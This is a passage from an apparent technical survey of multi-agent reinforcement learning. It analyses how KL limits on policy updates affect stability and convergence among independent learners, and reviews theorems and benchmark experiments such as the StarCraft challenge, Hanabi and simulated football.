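An update that uses the whole KL limit δ covers a distance of √(2δ), so a move of length D takes about D/√(2δ) updates. Moving an action's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 is a distance of about 1.85.

| KL limit δ | Updates needed to go from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 4 |
| 0.01 | about 13 |
| 0.01/27 ≈ 0.00037 | about 68 |
| 0.0000005 | about 1,850 |

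The third row shows each agent's limit when 27 agents split a joint limit of 0.01 equally. The last row shows the worst-case limit derived earlier for two agents with γ = 0.99. If every update uses 1,000 rounds of new data, the move takes about 13,000 rounds at δ = 0.01 and 1.85 million at the worst-case limit.

The number of updates needed grows with the square root of 1/δ, so a KL limit 100 times as strict requires only ten times as many updates. A stricter limit also reduces the critic's lag. If agent 2's probability rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 over 13 updates, agent 1's critic, with β = 0.1, ends up overrating action 1 by about 1.4. If the same rise takes 68 updates, the error is about 0.35.

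With more than two actions, the distance is 2 arccos Σ√(π_start(a) π_end(a)), which never exceeds π. So at δ = 0.01, about 22 updates in the right direction can make almost any change to the policy in a given state, however many actions there are. Learning takes longer in practice because noisy advantage estimates send some updates in the wrong direction, and the agent later has to undo them.

### How large a step the theory allows

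The best-developed theory of independent learning concerns potential games, in which any agent's gain from changing its own policy equals the change in a single common function, the potential. Games with a shared reward are the simplest case. The theorems cover independent natural policy gradient, which, with a separate parameter for each state and action, amounts to all agents making the mirror descent update at the same time.

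Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, proved that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium if the step size is small enough. The largest step size their proof allows shrinks with the square of the number of agents, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence. They point out that some limit on step size is unavoidable, because earlier work found chaotic behaviour in potential games with large steps.

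Later papers measure progress by the equilibrium gap, the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, showed that the average gap falls below ε after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε. Earlier results had needed 1/ε². (This is a different group from the Sun and colleagues who studied independent PPO.) The step size shrinks only with the square root of the number of agents, but the result has several conditions:

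- each agent knows its exact advantages in every state;
- every policy visits every state;
- the update's stationary points are isolated from one another;
- each agent's best action stays better than its second-best by some margin as learning settles;
- the rate applies only after a finite but unknown number of updates.

The guarantee also weakens when an agent rarely plays its best action. In a one-shot game with N agents and rewards between 0 and 1, the average gap after K updates is at most (2/K)(1 + 2√N/(cg)), where c is the lowest probability that any agent gives its best actions during training and g is the smallest margin between its best and second-best actions. With two agents and c = g = 0.1, the bound is 568/K, so guaranteeing an average gap of 0.01 takes about 57,000 updates. The number actually needed may be much lower. In a random three-agent game that Sun, Liu and colleagues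 simulated, c rose towards 1 and the margin settled at a positive value.

The margin condition fails in the two-agent game if both agents start with the same policy. Their policies approach p₁ = p₂ = 0.4, where both actions are worth 0.8, so the margin tends to zero.

Alatur, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games*, prove a slower rate, proportional to 1/ε², but it holds from the first update and does not need the margin condition. The number of updates grows with √N under KL regularization, where N is the number of agents, and with the total number of actions over all agents when the penalty is the squared Euclidean distance between policies. Their KL step size is the same as the one from 2023 once both are in the same notation, so the later theorem's contribution is the guarantee for early updates. It still assumes exact action values and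 isolated stationary points, and the bound still divides by c.

*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (Cen, Chen and Chi, 2022) adds an entropy bonus with coefficient τ, which removes the need for isolated points. Its theorem covers only one-shot games and shows that the updates converge to an equilibrium of the game with the bonus. Reaching an ordinary equilibrium to within ε takes a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. In return, the step size need not shrink as agents are added to a shared-reward game.

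The table compares the step sizes for a one-shot game with two actions per agent and a shared reward between 0 and 1.

| Theorem | Step size, 2 agents | Step size, 27 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 0.0023 | 0.000013 |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues; Alatur and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.096 |
| Cen and colleagues, small τ | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Rewards in the two-agent game span 3 units instead of 1, so the later theorems' limit of 0.35 corresponds to η ≈ 0.12. Near p₁ = p₂ = 0.4, each update multiplies a deviation that both agents share by 1 − 1.2η, so oscillations grow only if η is above 1.67. The later theorems' limit is therefore about 14 times lower than this threshold, and the 2021 theorem's limit is about 2,200 times lower.

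### Why more agents need not mean smaller steps

The interaction bound derived earlier, M N(N − 1)δ, overstates how quickly steps have to shrink as the team grows. It counts the worst possible interaction for every pair of agents, but a joint advantage that never exceeds M cannot contain that many large interactions at once.

To see this, write xᵢ for agent i's ratio minus 1. The joint ratio is the product of all the (1 + xᵢ), which expands to 1, plus the sum of the xᵢ, plus products of two or more of them. The interaction terms come from those products alone. Agents draw their actions independently, so the products are uncorrelated with one another. For small steps, the standard deviation of their sum is at most about √2 times the joint KL. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives, in any state,

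interaction terms ≤ about √2 M × joint KL

With 27 agents that each use δ, this bound is about 38Mδ, compared with 702Mδ for the earlier one. Under mirror descent, the agents' separate gains in a state add up to about 2/η times the joint KL, so they exceed the interactions whenever η is below √2/M, regardless of the number of agents.

The joint KL also stays small. In a shared-reward game, the variances of the agents' own advantages sum to at most the variance of the joint advantage, which is at most M². The joint KL of one round is therefore at most about η²M²/2. If 27 agents influence the reward equally, each has only a small advantage and takes a correspondingly small step. TRPO lacks this property because it scales every agent's step up to the full limit.

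These theorems also avoid the penalty that made the earlier limit so strict, the one for changed state frequencies. The exact expression for the team's gain averages the old advantages over the states the new policy visits. If every agent makes an exact mirror update in every state, its expected advantage is non-negative everywhere, so it does not matter which states become more common. At γ = 0.99, with two agents and rewards between 0 and 1, the permitted η is about 0.0035. If an agent's advantages have a standard deviation of 10, a tenth of the largest possible advantage, the KL of its update is about 0.0006. That is over 1,000 times the worst-case limit and close to the lower end of the range practitioners use.

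Exact policy evaluation thus makes the larger steps safe. With estimated advantages, an agent may make its policy worse in a rarely visited state, and the new joint policy may visit that state more often. Alatur and colleagues expect their Euclidean result to extend easily to estimated values, and note that other independent methods already have sample-based analyses. The KL version is harder to extend because noise could drive an agent's probability of its best action towards zero, which would make the bound useless. The 2026 analysis of PPO by Su and colleagues allows for a learned critic but covers only a single agent.

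### A fixed limit and linear regret

Li and colleagues approach the cost from the side of the individual agent. Its dynamic regret is the total reward it loses over T steps, compared with always earning the best long-run average available against the others' current policies. If no change in the others' joint policy exceeds a KL of δ, their theorem gives a regret bound proportional to

δ^(1/4) × T

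The remaining factors depend on the number of joint observations and on how long the agent needs to get from one observation to another. The derivation adds up the changes in the environment over T steps. Each change is at most proportional to √δ, so the total is at most proportional to √δ × T. The bound contains the square root of this total times T.

The proof has a gap, however. Its inequality gives a lower limit on the benchmark, but an upper limit on regret also requires the agent to learn well. Suppose agent 2 keeps p₂ at 0.1 forever, so δ = 0 and the bound is zero. If agent 1 always plays 0, it still loses 1.5 per round.

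Agents that use suitable algorithms do have a linear regret bound. Li and colleagues list the regret that single-agent methods achieve in changing environments, and in most cases it is proportional to C^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where C is the total change. Substituting √δ × T for C gives δ^(1/6) × T, so the bound on average regret per step stays the same however long training lasts. Halving that bound requires dividing the KL limit δ by 64, which makes the policies move at one-eighth the speed.

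One remedy is to shrink the limit during training. If δₜ is the limit at step t and B is the sum of the √δₜ, a second theorem by Li and colleagues gives a bound proportional to √(BT). This bound grows more slowly than T only if B does, though they describe it as sublinear. With a constant limit δ, B is √δ × T, so the bound is proportional to T.

The Fisher–Rao distance that the other agents' joint policy can cover is at most about √2 × B. A schedule with a small B therefore guarantees low regret by preventing the others from moving far. Starting from p = 0.1, consider three schedules for one agent:

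- With δₜ = 0.01/t, the agent can reach 0.9 after about 53 updates, and the average regret bound still tends to zero.
- With δₜ = 0.01/t², it needs about 280,000 updates.
- With δₜ = 0.01/t³, it never gets past about 0.24, however long it trains.

MAMT adapts its limits without following any such schedule. Li and colleagues call it nearly sublinear because the agents' limits added up to less than the overall cap at 84% to 95% of time steps, depending on the task. This does not show that the policies changed less and less over time. If the policies converge, they stop changing, and the actual regret can then be sublinear even under a constant limit.

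### Giving agents different learning rates

A designer can slow most of the agents and let one learn quickly, instead of slowing them all equally. In *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023) rotate the fast role among the agents after a fixed number of training steps. If the fast and slow learning rates were equal, this would be ordinary independent learning, and if the slow rate were zero, the agents would take turns learning.

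In the example that motivates the method, three agents each receive a noisy measurement of the same quantity, and the goal is for the average of their estimates to be accurate. If every agent responds fully to the others' current rules, all three correct the same error at once and overshoot, so the error grows by a factor of 4/3 per round. If they take turns, the error falls to 0.54 of its size after all three have had a turn, or by a factor of 0.82 per turn.

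Smaller simultaneous steps also work here. If each agent moves only halfway to its best response, the slowest-decaying part of the error shrinks to 0.83 times its previous size each round. Turn-taking and halved steps are about equally fast per update in this example.

Rotating which agent learns fast can work better than slowing all agents equally. With ten agents and a slow rate one tenth of the fast one, the nine slow agents' joint KL is only 0.09 times the fast agent's, because KL grows with the square of the step. Over a full rotation, each agent moves at 19% of the fast speed on average. If all ten agents always moved at that speed, any agent's nine teammates would have a joint KL of 0.32 times the fast agent's, more than three times as much as the slow agents have under rotation. Under rotation, each slow agent still has one fast-changing teammate, but it isn't learning much during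 that time.

In 2023, Nekoei and colleagues tested versions based on independent PPO and independent Q-learning on 12 cooperative tasks, with two to ten agents and five random seeds. They scaled each task's returns from 0 to 1.

| Algorithm | Mean, one rate | Mean, two rates | Median, one rate | Median, two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 0.534 | 0.599 | 0.578 | 0.714 |
| Independent Q-learning | 0.363 | 0.404 | 0.464 | 0.507 |

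The Q-learning version also beat pure turn-taking on almost all tasks. But the scores come from the best settings, which favors the new method because it has three settings to tune (two learning rates and the switching period) and the baseline has one. In a fairer test that gave both Q-learning versions 50 tuning trials per task, the two-rate version did better on seven of ten tasks. The agents must also agree on the schedule in advance.

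### Faster critics and learned models

A faster critic reduces the lag, d/β, without slowing the actors. Raising β tenfold reduces the lag as much as making the KL limit 100 times as strict. It makes the critic's estimates noisier, but the stricter limit would require ten times as many updates. Even a perfect critic would not remove the interaction terms.

Luo and colleagues object to relying on small steps at all. They accept that TRPO-style limits would keep the state frequencies stable, but argue that this means "much slower convergence", especially in fully decentralized learning, where agents must search a large space of joint policies without coordinating. The counts above support this for limits strict enough to carry a worst-case guarantee, but at δ = 0.01 the limit itself slows convergence only slightly. The paper's experiments don't settle the question, because they used the same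 settings for every method and never varied the size of the limit.

Their alternative is the learned environment model described earlier. In two simulated football tasks, with five runs each, they compared three methods:

| Task | Independent TRPO | With a learned model | With a model that predicts changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and Pass | 48% | 53% | 57% |
| 3 vs 1 with Keeper | 27% | 30% | 36% |

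The percentages show how often the team scored. The baseline already had a KL limit, so the model's benefit was in addition to the limit's. On simulated robots whose joints are separate agents, the model without prediction did no better than independent PPO and sometimes did worse. Adjacent joints affect each other strongly, so a model that lags behind the other agents' policies soon becomes misleading.

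The model also adds a first-order penalty. The improvement guarantee subtracts 4r_max/(1 − γ)² times the TV of the agent's own update, plus terms for the model's errors. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the amount subtracted is at least twice the largest gain the update could produce. The support for the method is therefore empirical, as it is with the bounds for independent PPO and DPO.

### Poor equilibria

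Small steps help agents follow their gradients accurately, but those gradients may lead to a poor outcome. If both agents in the two-agent game start with the same policy, they make the same updates and their policies stay identical, so the best they can reach is the equilibrium at 0.4, with a reward of 0.8. A small KL limit prevents them from overshooting this point but doesn't bring them closer to the outcomes worth 2.

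This equilibrium is a saddle point because the reward falls if the agents move in the same direction and rises if they move apart. If the agents have separate networks, sampling noise soon makes their policies slightly different, and each mirror descent update then multiplies the difference by about 1 + 1.2η. The difference takes about 8 updates to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 at η = 0.3 and about 65 at η = 0.03, so smaller steps also delay the escape from the saddle point.

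Noise helps less in the matching game from the entropy example, whose two matching outcomes are worth 1 and 0.7. Each player prefers the better action only if the other plays it with probability above 0.41. If both start below that, small steps take them to the outcome worth 0.7. Once there, neither can gain by switching alone. They could escape by switching together, but a KL limit prevents such large simultaneous changes.

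Parameter sharing can make a poor outcome permanent. If two agents use one network and receive identical inputs, they always have the same p, and the best reward they can achieve with any network parameters is 0.8. The shortfall grows quickly with team size. Li and colleagues cite a result by Kuba and colleagues for a game with an even number of agents, n, in which the team earns 1 only if one particular half plays 0 and the other half plays 1, or the reverse. Separate policies can earn 1, but a shared policy earns at most 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.002 for ten. Adding each agent's index to the input removes this restriction, though the agents still have to learn which role each should take.

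### Cycling in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so there is no common potential for both to climb. Sun, Liu and colleagues note that their algorithm would fail even on tic-tac-toe. A simpler example has one agent choosing a number x to maximize xy while the other chooses y to minimize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, then

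x_new = x + ηy and y_new = y − ηx

Squaring both and adding them cancels the cross terms, which leaves

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The agents therefore spiral outwards at every step size, though more slowly with smaller steps. The squared distance from equilibrium doubles in about 70 updates with η = 0.1 and in about 6,900 with η = 0.01. If the agents take turns updating, they stay on a closed loop around the equilibrium without converging to it.

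Measuring the steps in KL does not change this. Suppose that two agents make simultaneous mirror updates with the same η in a one-state zero-sum game, and that its equilibrium policies π* give every action some probability. From the update formula, each agent's KL from equilibrium changes by

KL(π*, new) − KL(π*, old) = ln Z − η × (its average advantage under π*)

Adding this up over both agents cancels the advantage terms, because an agent that plays its equilibrium policy here earns the same amount whatever the other does. And ln Z is exactly KL(old, new), because the old policy's advantages average to zero. So, with sums over the two agents,

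Σ KL(π*, new) = Σ KL(π*, old) + Σ KL(old, new)

The agents' total KL from equilibrium rises by exactly the total KL of their policy updates. If two agents each use 0.01 per update, it rises by 2 in 100 updates. A KL limit sets how fast the agents drift from equilibrium, and only a limit of zero stops the drift.

### Two remedies for cycling

An entropy bonus pulls each policy towards randomness. Cen and colleagues write the resulting update, for one-shot games, as

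π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a)^(1 − ητ) × exp(η r(a))

where r(a) is the agent's expected reward for action a. The exponent 1 − ητ makes the agent gradually forget its old policy, which damps the cycle. In the xy game, a penalty of τx²/2 for one agent and τy²/2 for the other has the same effect. Each update then multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − ητ)² + η²

The squared distance shrinks with each update whenever η is less than 2τ/(1 + τ²). The inward pull is proportional to η and the outward drift to η², so small steps now lead to convergence. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the squared distance halves in about 92 updates. A KL limit helps here by keeping the steps small enough for the pull to exceed the drift. Cen and colleagues report that earlier work had shown fast, geometric convergence for regularized methods in two-player zero-sum games.

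But the bonus also changes where learning ends up, and in the two-agent coordination game this can lower the team's reward. If τ is above 1.25, the good outcomes, in which one agent plays 1 and the other plays 0, are no longer equilibria. In the only equilibrium left, each agent plays 1 with a probability of about 0.45 or more, and the expected reward is below 0.79. A bonus large enough to stop cycling in one game may therefore prevent agents from specializing in another game.

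The second remedy is to let one agent learn much faster than its opponent. Nekoei and colleagues report that Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich showed in 2020 that two independent policy-gradient agents in a zero-sum game converge to a min-max equilibrium if their learning rates follow a two-timescale rule. In this equilibrium, each agent does as well as possible against its worst-case opponent. The faster agent stays close to its best response, so the slower one in effect improves its own worst case.

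Different learning rates alone do not make the xy game converge if x and y can be any numbers. With step sizes η for x and κ for y, the quantity κx² + ηy² still grows by a factor of 1 + ηκ at each update. If x and y instead measure how far a probability is from one half, they must stay between −½ and ½. The fast agent then keeps hitting the edge of its range, which stops the growth. For small steps, the slow agent ends up within about ½√(η/κ) of its equilibrium, or 0.05 if the fast agent learns 100 times as quickly.

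The fast agent keeps swinging from one extreme to the other, so only the slow agent ends up with a useful policy. But the small updates that keep the slow agent stable also make it take longer to reach the equilibrium. With η = 0.001 and κ = 0.1, it needs about 800 updates to get there from x = 0.4, because it moves by only 0.0005 per update even when its opponent is at the edge of its range.

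## What experiments have found

An experiment can show that limiting policy change helps because it makes each agent's environment more stable only if it varies the limit, holds everything else fixed, and measures both the return and the change in the environment. Most published comparisons are between whole algorithms, which also differ in their critics, use of data and tuning. The early evidence comes mainly from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of combat maps like those in the replay experiments described earlier.

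### Independent PPO with and without clipping

In 2020, one of the strongest methods on SMAC was QMIX, a form of Q-learning that uses the global state to combine the agents' separate action values into a joint value. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested independent PPO on 16 maps. Each agent's critic used only local observations, but the agents shared one actor network and one critic network. With a clip range of ε = 0.2, independent PPO clearly beat QMIX on three difficult maps.

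In the more informative experiment, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested these agents on six maps with different combinations of value clipping and the usual policy clipping. Value clipping restricts how far the critic's estimates move in one update. With neither kind of clipping, the agents did poorly on all six maps. Policy clipping was essential, while value clipping helped only on some maps.

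Lowering the learning rate of the unclipped agents did not produce the same gains as clipping, which suggests that clipping did not help merely by slowing the policy down. A lower learning rate shrinks every update, whereas clipping only stops updates from samples whose ratios have already moved too far.

This is good evidence that PPO's limit matters on these maps, but weaker evidence about non-stationarity, which the experiment did not measure. The simulated robots in Schulman and colleagues' 2015 experiments had no teammates and still needed a suitable limit to learn to walk. Repeating the test with teammates whose policies are fixed would show how much of the benefit comes from a steadier environment and how much any PPO agent would get even if its teammates were not learning. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues claim only that the clipped objective "might mitigate" certain forms of non-stationarity.

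### Centralized critics in the early comparisons

The 2020 study also compared independent PPO with MAPPO, its counterpart with a centralized critic, and found MAPPO much worse on some hard maps. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compared both methods on 23 SMAC maps with six seeds each and found almost no such gap. The table gives median win rates on the three hard maps in both comparisons, each with six to eight agents.

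| Map | Independent PPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | Independent PPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% | 98.4% | 100% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% | 84.4% | 88.3% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% | 82.8% | 84.4% |

On the corridor map, the 2020 version of MAPPO never won and the 2021 version always won. Both had a centralized critic, so something else in the implementation must have made the difference. One candidate is the critic's input, which was the global state in 2020 and also included information specific to each agent in 2021. As in Amato's tiger example, a critic given only the global state can mislead agents that act on local histories.

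Yu and colleagues did find a gap on the map with 27 agents, where independent PPO won 69.5% of games and MAPPO won 93.8%, or 85.9% with a different critic input. Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, shows a clearer trend. With at least three seeds per setting, the average scores out of 25 were:

| Players | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 |
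| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 |

The gap widens with every added player. We would expect this if a local critic tracks teammates less accurately as their number grows, but also if the missing information matters more in a larger game. Both methods use clipping, so the comparison doesn't show whether a different limit on policy updates would have closed the gap.

In simulated football, each agent's observation already contains the full state, so independent PPO and PPO with a centralized critic are equivalent. With six seeds, PPO beat QMIX in all six scenarios. In the scenario with three attackers against a single defender, PPO scored in 88% of attempts and QMIX in 8%. These results strongly favor PPO as a whole, but they are weak evidence about the effect of clipping because QMIX differs from PPO in nearly every respect.

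### Changing only the clip range

Sun and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the limit. They varied ε but kept the rest of independent PPO the same, and recorded both the agents' returns and the policy changes covered earlier. Their agents shared parameters and used recurrent networks.

With ε = 0.1, returns rose steadily and were the highest on all four maps in the main comparison. With ε = 0.5 or 1, learning soon stalled at a poor level, especially on the maps with 10 and 27 agents. When ε = 1, the clip range extends from 0 to 2. Since no ratio can fall below 0, clipping then places no limit on how far the agent can cut an action's probability.

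Very small values of ε also failed. On maps with five and eight agents, updates at ε = 0.01 could be too small to improve the policy effectively. For the maps with 10 and 27 agents, Sun and colleagues recommend values such as 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03.

This range is roughly what one would expect, because the joint KL is the sum of the agents' KLs. For small changes, each agent's KL is proportional to ε², so N agents keep the same joint KL if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If an ε of 0.1 suits five agents, this rule gives 0.07 for ten and 0.04 for 27. Sun and colleagues' theory instead makes ε proportional to 1/N, which would give 0.05 and 0.02. The experiments are too coarse to show which rule is better, and the maps differ in difficulty as well as in the number of agents.

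The sweep shows that the size of the limit affects how well these teams learn, but not why. A large ε also harms a lone PPO agent, by letting its policy change a lot in response to noisy advantage estimates, and the experiment had no condition in which teammates stayed fixed. The effect was stronger on maps with more agents, which suggests that interaction between the agents contributes, since problems that also affect a lone agent should not depend on team size.

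Independent PPO and MAPPO performed about equally well with ε set to 0.1 on three maps and 0.05 on a fourth. Sun and colleagues conclude that how the critic is trained may matter less than the limit on policy updates. The Hanabi results suggest that this holds for some games but not others.

### Clipping the joint ratio

Sun and colleagues also tried clipping the joint ratio instead of each agent's own ratio. On the maps with 10 and 27 agents, joint clipping did better at ε = 0.1, and by a wider margin at ε = 0.5. They suggest that splitting the trust region evenly among the agents may be a poor way to enforce it.

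But the same ε is a much stricter limit when it applies to the joint ratio. If all 27 agents raise the probabilities of their chosen actions by the same factor, the joint ratio reaches 1.1 when each agent's ratio is only 1.0035. If their log ratios have random signs and partly cancel, each agent's ratio can typically change by about 1.8%. Joint clipping at 0.1 may therefore act like independent clipping at 0.02 or less. Smaller values of ε suited these maps anyway, so some or all of joint clipping's advantage could come from the stricter limit. Tuning ε separately for each method would show whether it does.

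### Agents with separate networks

Few of these experiments test independent learning in the strict sense, because the agents share parameters. Su and Lu gave every agent its own networks when they compared DPO, their method with two adaptive KL penalties, with independent PPO. They used five seeds and 14 tasks:

- a randomly generated game with 100 states, six agents and five actions per agent;
- three movement tasks with five agents, such as forming a circle around a landmark;
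- five simulated robots, each divided among three to 17 agents;
- five SMAC maps, including the one with 27 agents.

DPO finished ahead on all 14, although it sometimes learned more slowly at first. Su and Lu present this as evidence for their theory, but the working algorithm departs from that theory, as described earlier. The comparison was also uneven, because DPO had a different KL target for each environment, while independent PPO kept ε = 0.2 everywhere and made 15 passes over each batch. Judging by Sun and colleagues' results, 0.2 is probably too loose for 17 or 27 agents.

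In the random game, Su and Lu also ran independent PPO with an ordinary adaptive KL penalty in place of clipping. It did better than the clipped version and nearly as well as DPO, though less steadily. Most of DPO's advantage in this game therefore seems to come from its tuned KL penalty rather than its extra square-root term. All of the methods stayed well below the best possible return, which the researchers could calculate exactly because the game was small.

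They used the same game to vary the KL target itself:

| KL target | Result for DPO |
|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | Relatively low performance |
| 0.1 | Best of the four |
| 1 | Strongly fluctuating returns |

This is the closest published experiment to a clean test of the KL limit among independent learners. As in Sun and colleagues' results, performance was worse when the limit was very tight or very loose. But the best target was surprisingly loose. If the KL were 0.1 in every state, the bound derived earlier would allow the other five agents to shift one agent's transition probabilities by up to √(5 × 0.1/2) = 0.5 in a single update. A target of 0.001 would cap the shift at 0.05, but the agents did worse with it.

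The setting that kept the environment steadiest did not produce the best policies. One likely reason is slower learning, since a limit 100 times as strict requires about ten times as many updates. Su and Lu did not measure how much the environment moved in practice, so its steadiness can be judged only from the bound. They also found that suitable targets differ between environments, so 0.1 is not a general recommendation.

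### Adding a limit to a centralized method

Li and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with all this. They compared MAMT, their method for learning each agent's limit, with several others on four cooperative tasks. MAAC was one of the baselines, an actor-critic method whose centralized critics learn how much attention to pay to each other agent. Another, MA-PPO, combined PPO with MADDPG. They treat the difference between MAAC and MA-PPO as a test of adding a single-agent trust region to multi-agent learning:

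| Task | MA-PPO compared with MAAC |
|---|---|
| Spread (agents cover landmarks) | Slightly better |
| Rover-Tower | No noticeable improvement |
| Pursuit | No noticeable improvement |
| Multi-Walker (walking robots carry a load) | Worse |

Researchers who compared MAAC with MA-PPO concluded that putting a PPO-style limit directly into a multi-agent method does not reliably help. That conclusion is fair for these two algorithms, but they differ in more than the limit. MAAC learns from a replay buffer and PPO normally does not, so MA-PPO may have learned less efficiently for reasons unrelated to its trust region.

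The same experiments allow a cleaner comparison using MAMD, a version of MAMT without the network that adjusts the limits. MAMD is essentially MAAC with an equally strong KL penalty for every agent. Li and colleagues report that even this simple way of dividing the limit among agents noticeably improved results in simple scenarios. MAMT improved on the baselines in all four tasks. It performed about as well as MAMD in Spread and Multi-Walker, and better in Rover-Tower and Pursuit, which had more agents and less stable dependencies between them.

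These results fit Sun and colleagues' better than the headline suggests. In their sweep, the same algorithm went from performing well to performing badly when only ε changed. A comparison between one PPO configuration and one unrelated baseline can therefore come out either way, depending on whether ε, the number of passes and the number of agents match. A limit should also help less if the method already changes its policies slowly. All of the agents in MAMT's experiments had centralized critics, so there was less non-stationarity for a limit to correct than there would be among independent learners.

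Li and colleagues measured something close to non-stationarity, which most studies don't measure. MAMT kept the policies' KL divergences under control, and the gap between each agent's predictions of the others and their actual behaviour shrank during training. The shrinking gap is hard to interpret because the prediction models improve with training, so it can shrink even if the policies keep changing at the same speed. Even without a KL limit, policies would also change less as learning converged.

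### A 2026 test against near-optimal policies

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks small enough for a centralized planner to find a near-optimal policy. Comparing a team with that policy shows roughly how far it is from the best it could do, which StarCraft win rates don't show. Each of four agents looks after one deteriorating component and can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. The system works as long as at least k of the four components work, so every component is needed when k = 4 and any one is enough when k = 1.

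A simplified version with two broken components shows why this choice of k matters. Suppose a repair costs 1, a system failure costs 10, and the other agent repairs its component with probability p. If the system needs both components, an agent should repair its own whenever p is above 0.1, so its reason to repair gets stronger as the other agent learns to repair. If one component is enough, the agent should repair only while p is below 0.9. Its best action therefore reverses once the other agent's learning raises p above 0.9, just as the best action reverses at p₂ = 0.4 in the two-agent game.

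Bhustali and colleagues trained nine algorithms with ten seeds each. The table shows how much more the best run of each PPO method cost than the near-optimal policy.

| Components needed | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| 1 of 4 | 8.6% | 7.4% |

MAPPO and independent PPO perform similarly throughout, and neither is consistently better. In the last system, MAPPO had the best single run, but independent PPO had a lower median cost (55.9 against 56.8) and a lower cost in its worst run. This supports the older finding that the type of critic often matters little. Both methods perform worse as redundancy increases, as do the other decentralized methods, whose average excess cost rises from 0.3% to 10.3%. The pattern persisted with two or three components, with a smaller penalty for failure, and with a separate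 software library.

Giving the agents more information does not remove the problem. In one method, every actor saw the whole team's information but the agents still chose their actions separately, and excess cost also rose, from about 0.3% to 6.8%. The difficulty lies at least partly in deciding which agents should do the repairs, which a KL limit does not determine.

The Climb Game is a standard test of coordination in which two agents each pick one of three actions. The best joint action pays 11, but if either agent switches alone to its second action, the payoff is −30. Over 30 seeds, Bhustali and colleagues found that a single controller consistently reached the best return, while MAPPO failed to reach it and independent PPO performed similarly to MAPPO. Against a teammate that picks at random, the action needed for 11 earns (11 − 30 + 0)/3 ≈ −6.3 on average. Both agents therefore learn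 to avoid it, and smaller updates would also lead them away from it.

The study also includes an independent actor-critic method without clipping. When one of four components was enough, two of its ten runs ended with costs of about 222, more than four times the near-optimal 50.4. The worst run of independent PPO cost 62.6. Clipping may not explain this difference, because the unclipped method also learned from a replay buffer and trained for 2.5 million steps instead of 20 million. However, another unclipped method, with a centralized critic, the same kind of buffer and the same number of steps, had no such failures. Its worst run cost 58.6, less than the worst run of either PPO method. The better-informed critic seems to have prevented collapse here without any limit on policy updates.

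Two design choices restrict what the study can show about KL limits. Every PPO run used a clip range of 0.1, so the study did not test a tighter or looser one. Each run was also scored by the best of its 11 checkpoints, which hides any collapse after a good policy was reached. This scoring is reasonable for measuring what an algorithm can achieve, but it leaves out much of the instability that a KL limit is meant to prevent.

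### Shared parameters and repeated passes

Several features of these experiments, most obviously parameter sharing, could make learning stable or unstable in ways that look like an effect of the limit. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, independent PPO with shared parameters won 69.5% of games on the 27-agent map and 86.7% on MMM2, another hard map. Su and Lu used code from the same project but gave each agent its own networks and removed the special techniques for SMAC. Neither independent PPO nor DPO could then win on either map, so Su and Lu had to compare rewards instead.

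We can't attribute the whole effect to parameter sharing, because it was not the only difference. Sharing does let one network learn from 27 agents' data. It also makes an agent's own probability ratio a rough guide to how its teammates are changing, because the same update changes them all. Clipping may therefore work better with shared parameters than among agents whose networks are updated separately.

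The effect of the number of passes over each batch is harder to separate from that of clipping, because clipping does nothing on the first gradient step. The damage from removing clipping, as in the 2020 experiment, therefore depends on how often the agents reuse their data. Agents also learn more from each batch when they make more passes, so an experiment that varies the number of passes changes the speed of learning, the age of the data and the size of the policy change at the same time.

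### Normalization

The scale of the critic's targets also matters. In the repeated two-agent game with γ = 0.9, the value rises from 3.5, when both agents play 1 a tenth of the time, to 20 under the best joint policy. An agent's critic has to track this growth as well as the changes in teammates' behavior. Value normalization rescales the critic's targets as they grow, which can steady its training without slowing the policies. Yu and colleagues also tried value and reward normalization when they tuned the competing off-policy methods, which makes their comparison fairer.

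PPO implementations usually also normalize the advantages, dividing them by their standard deviation in the batch. As with TRPO's fixed step length, an agent's update is then as large when its actions differ little in value as when they differ a lot. In the two-agent game at p₁ = 0.1, the exact advantages become 3 and −0.33 whether action 1 is better for agent 1 by 1.5 or by 0.05. Noise in real advantage estimates weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that normalizing once before training on the data worked better than normalizing in every minibatch.

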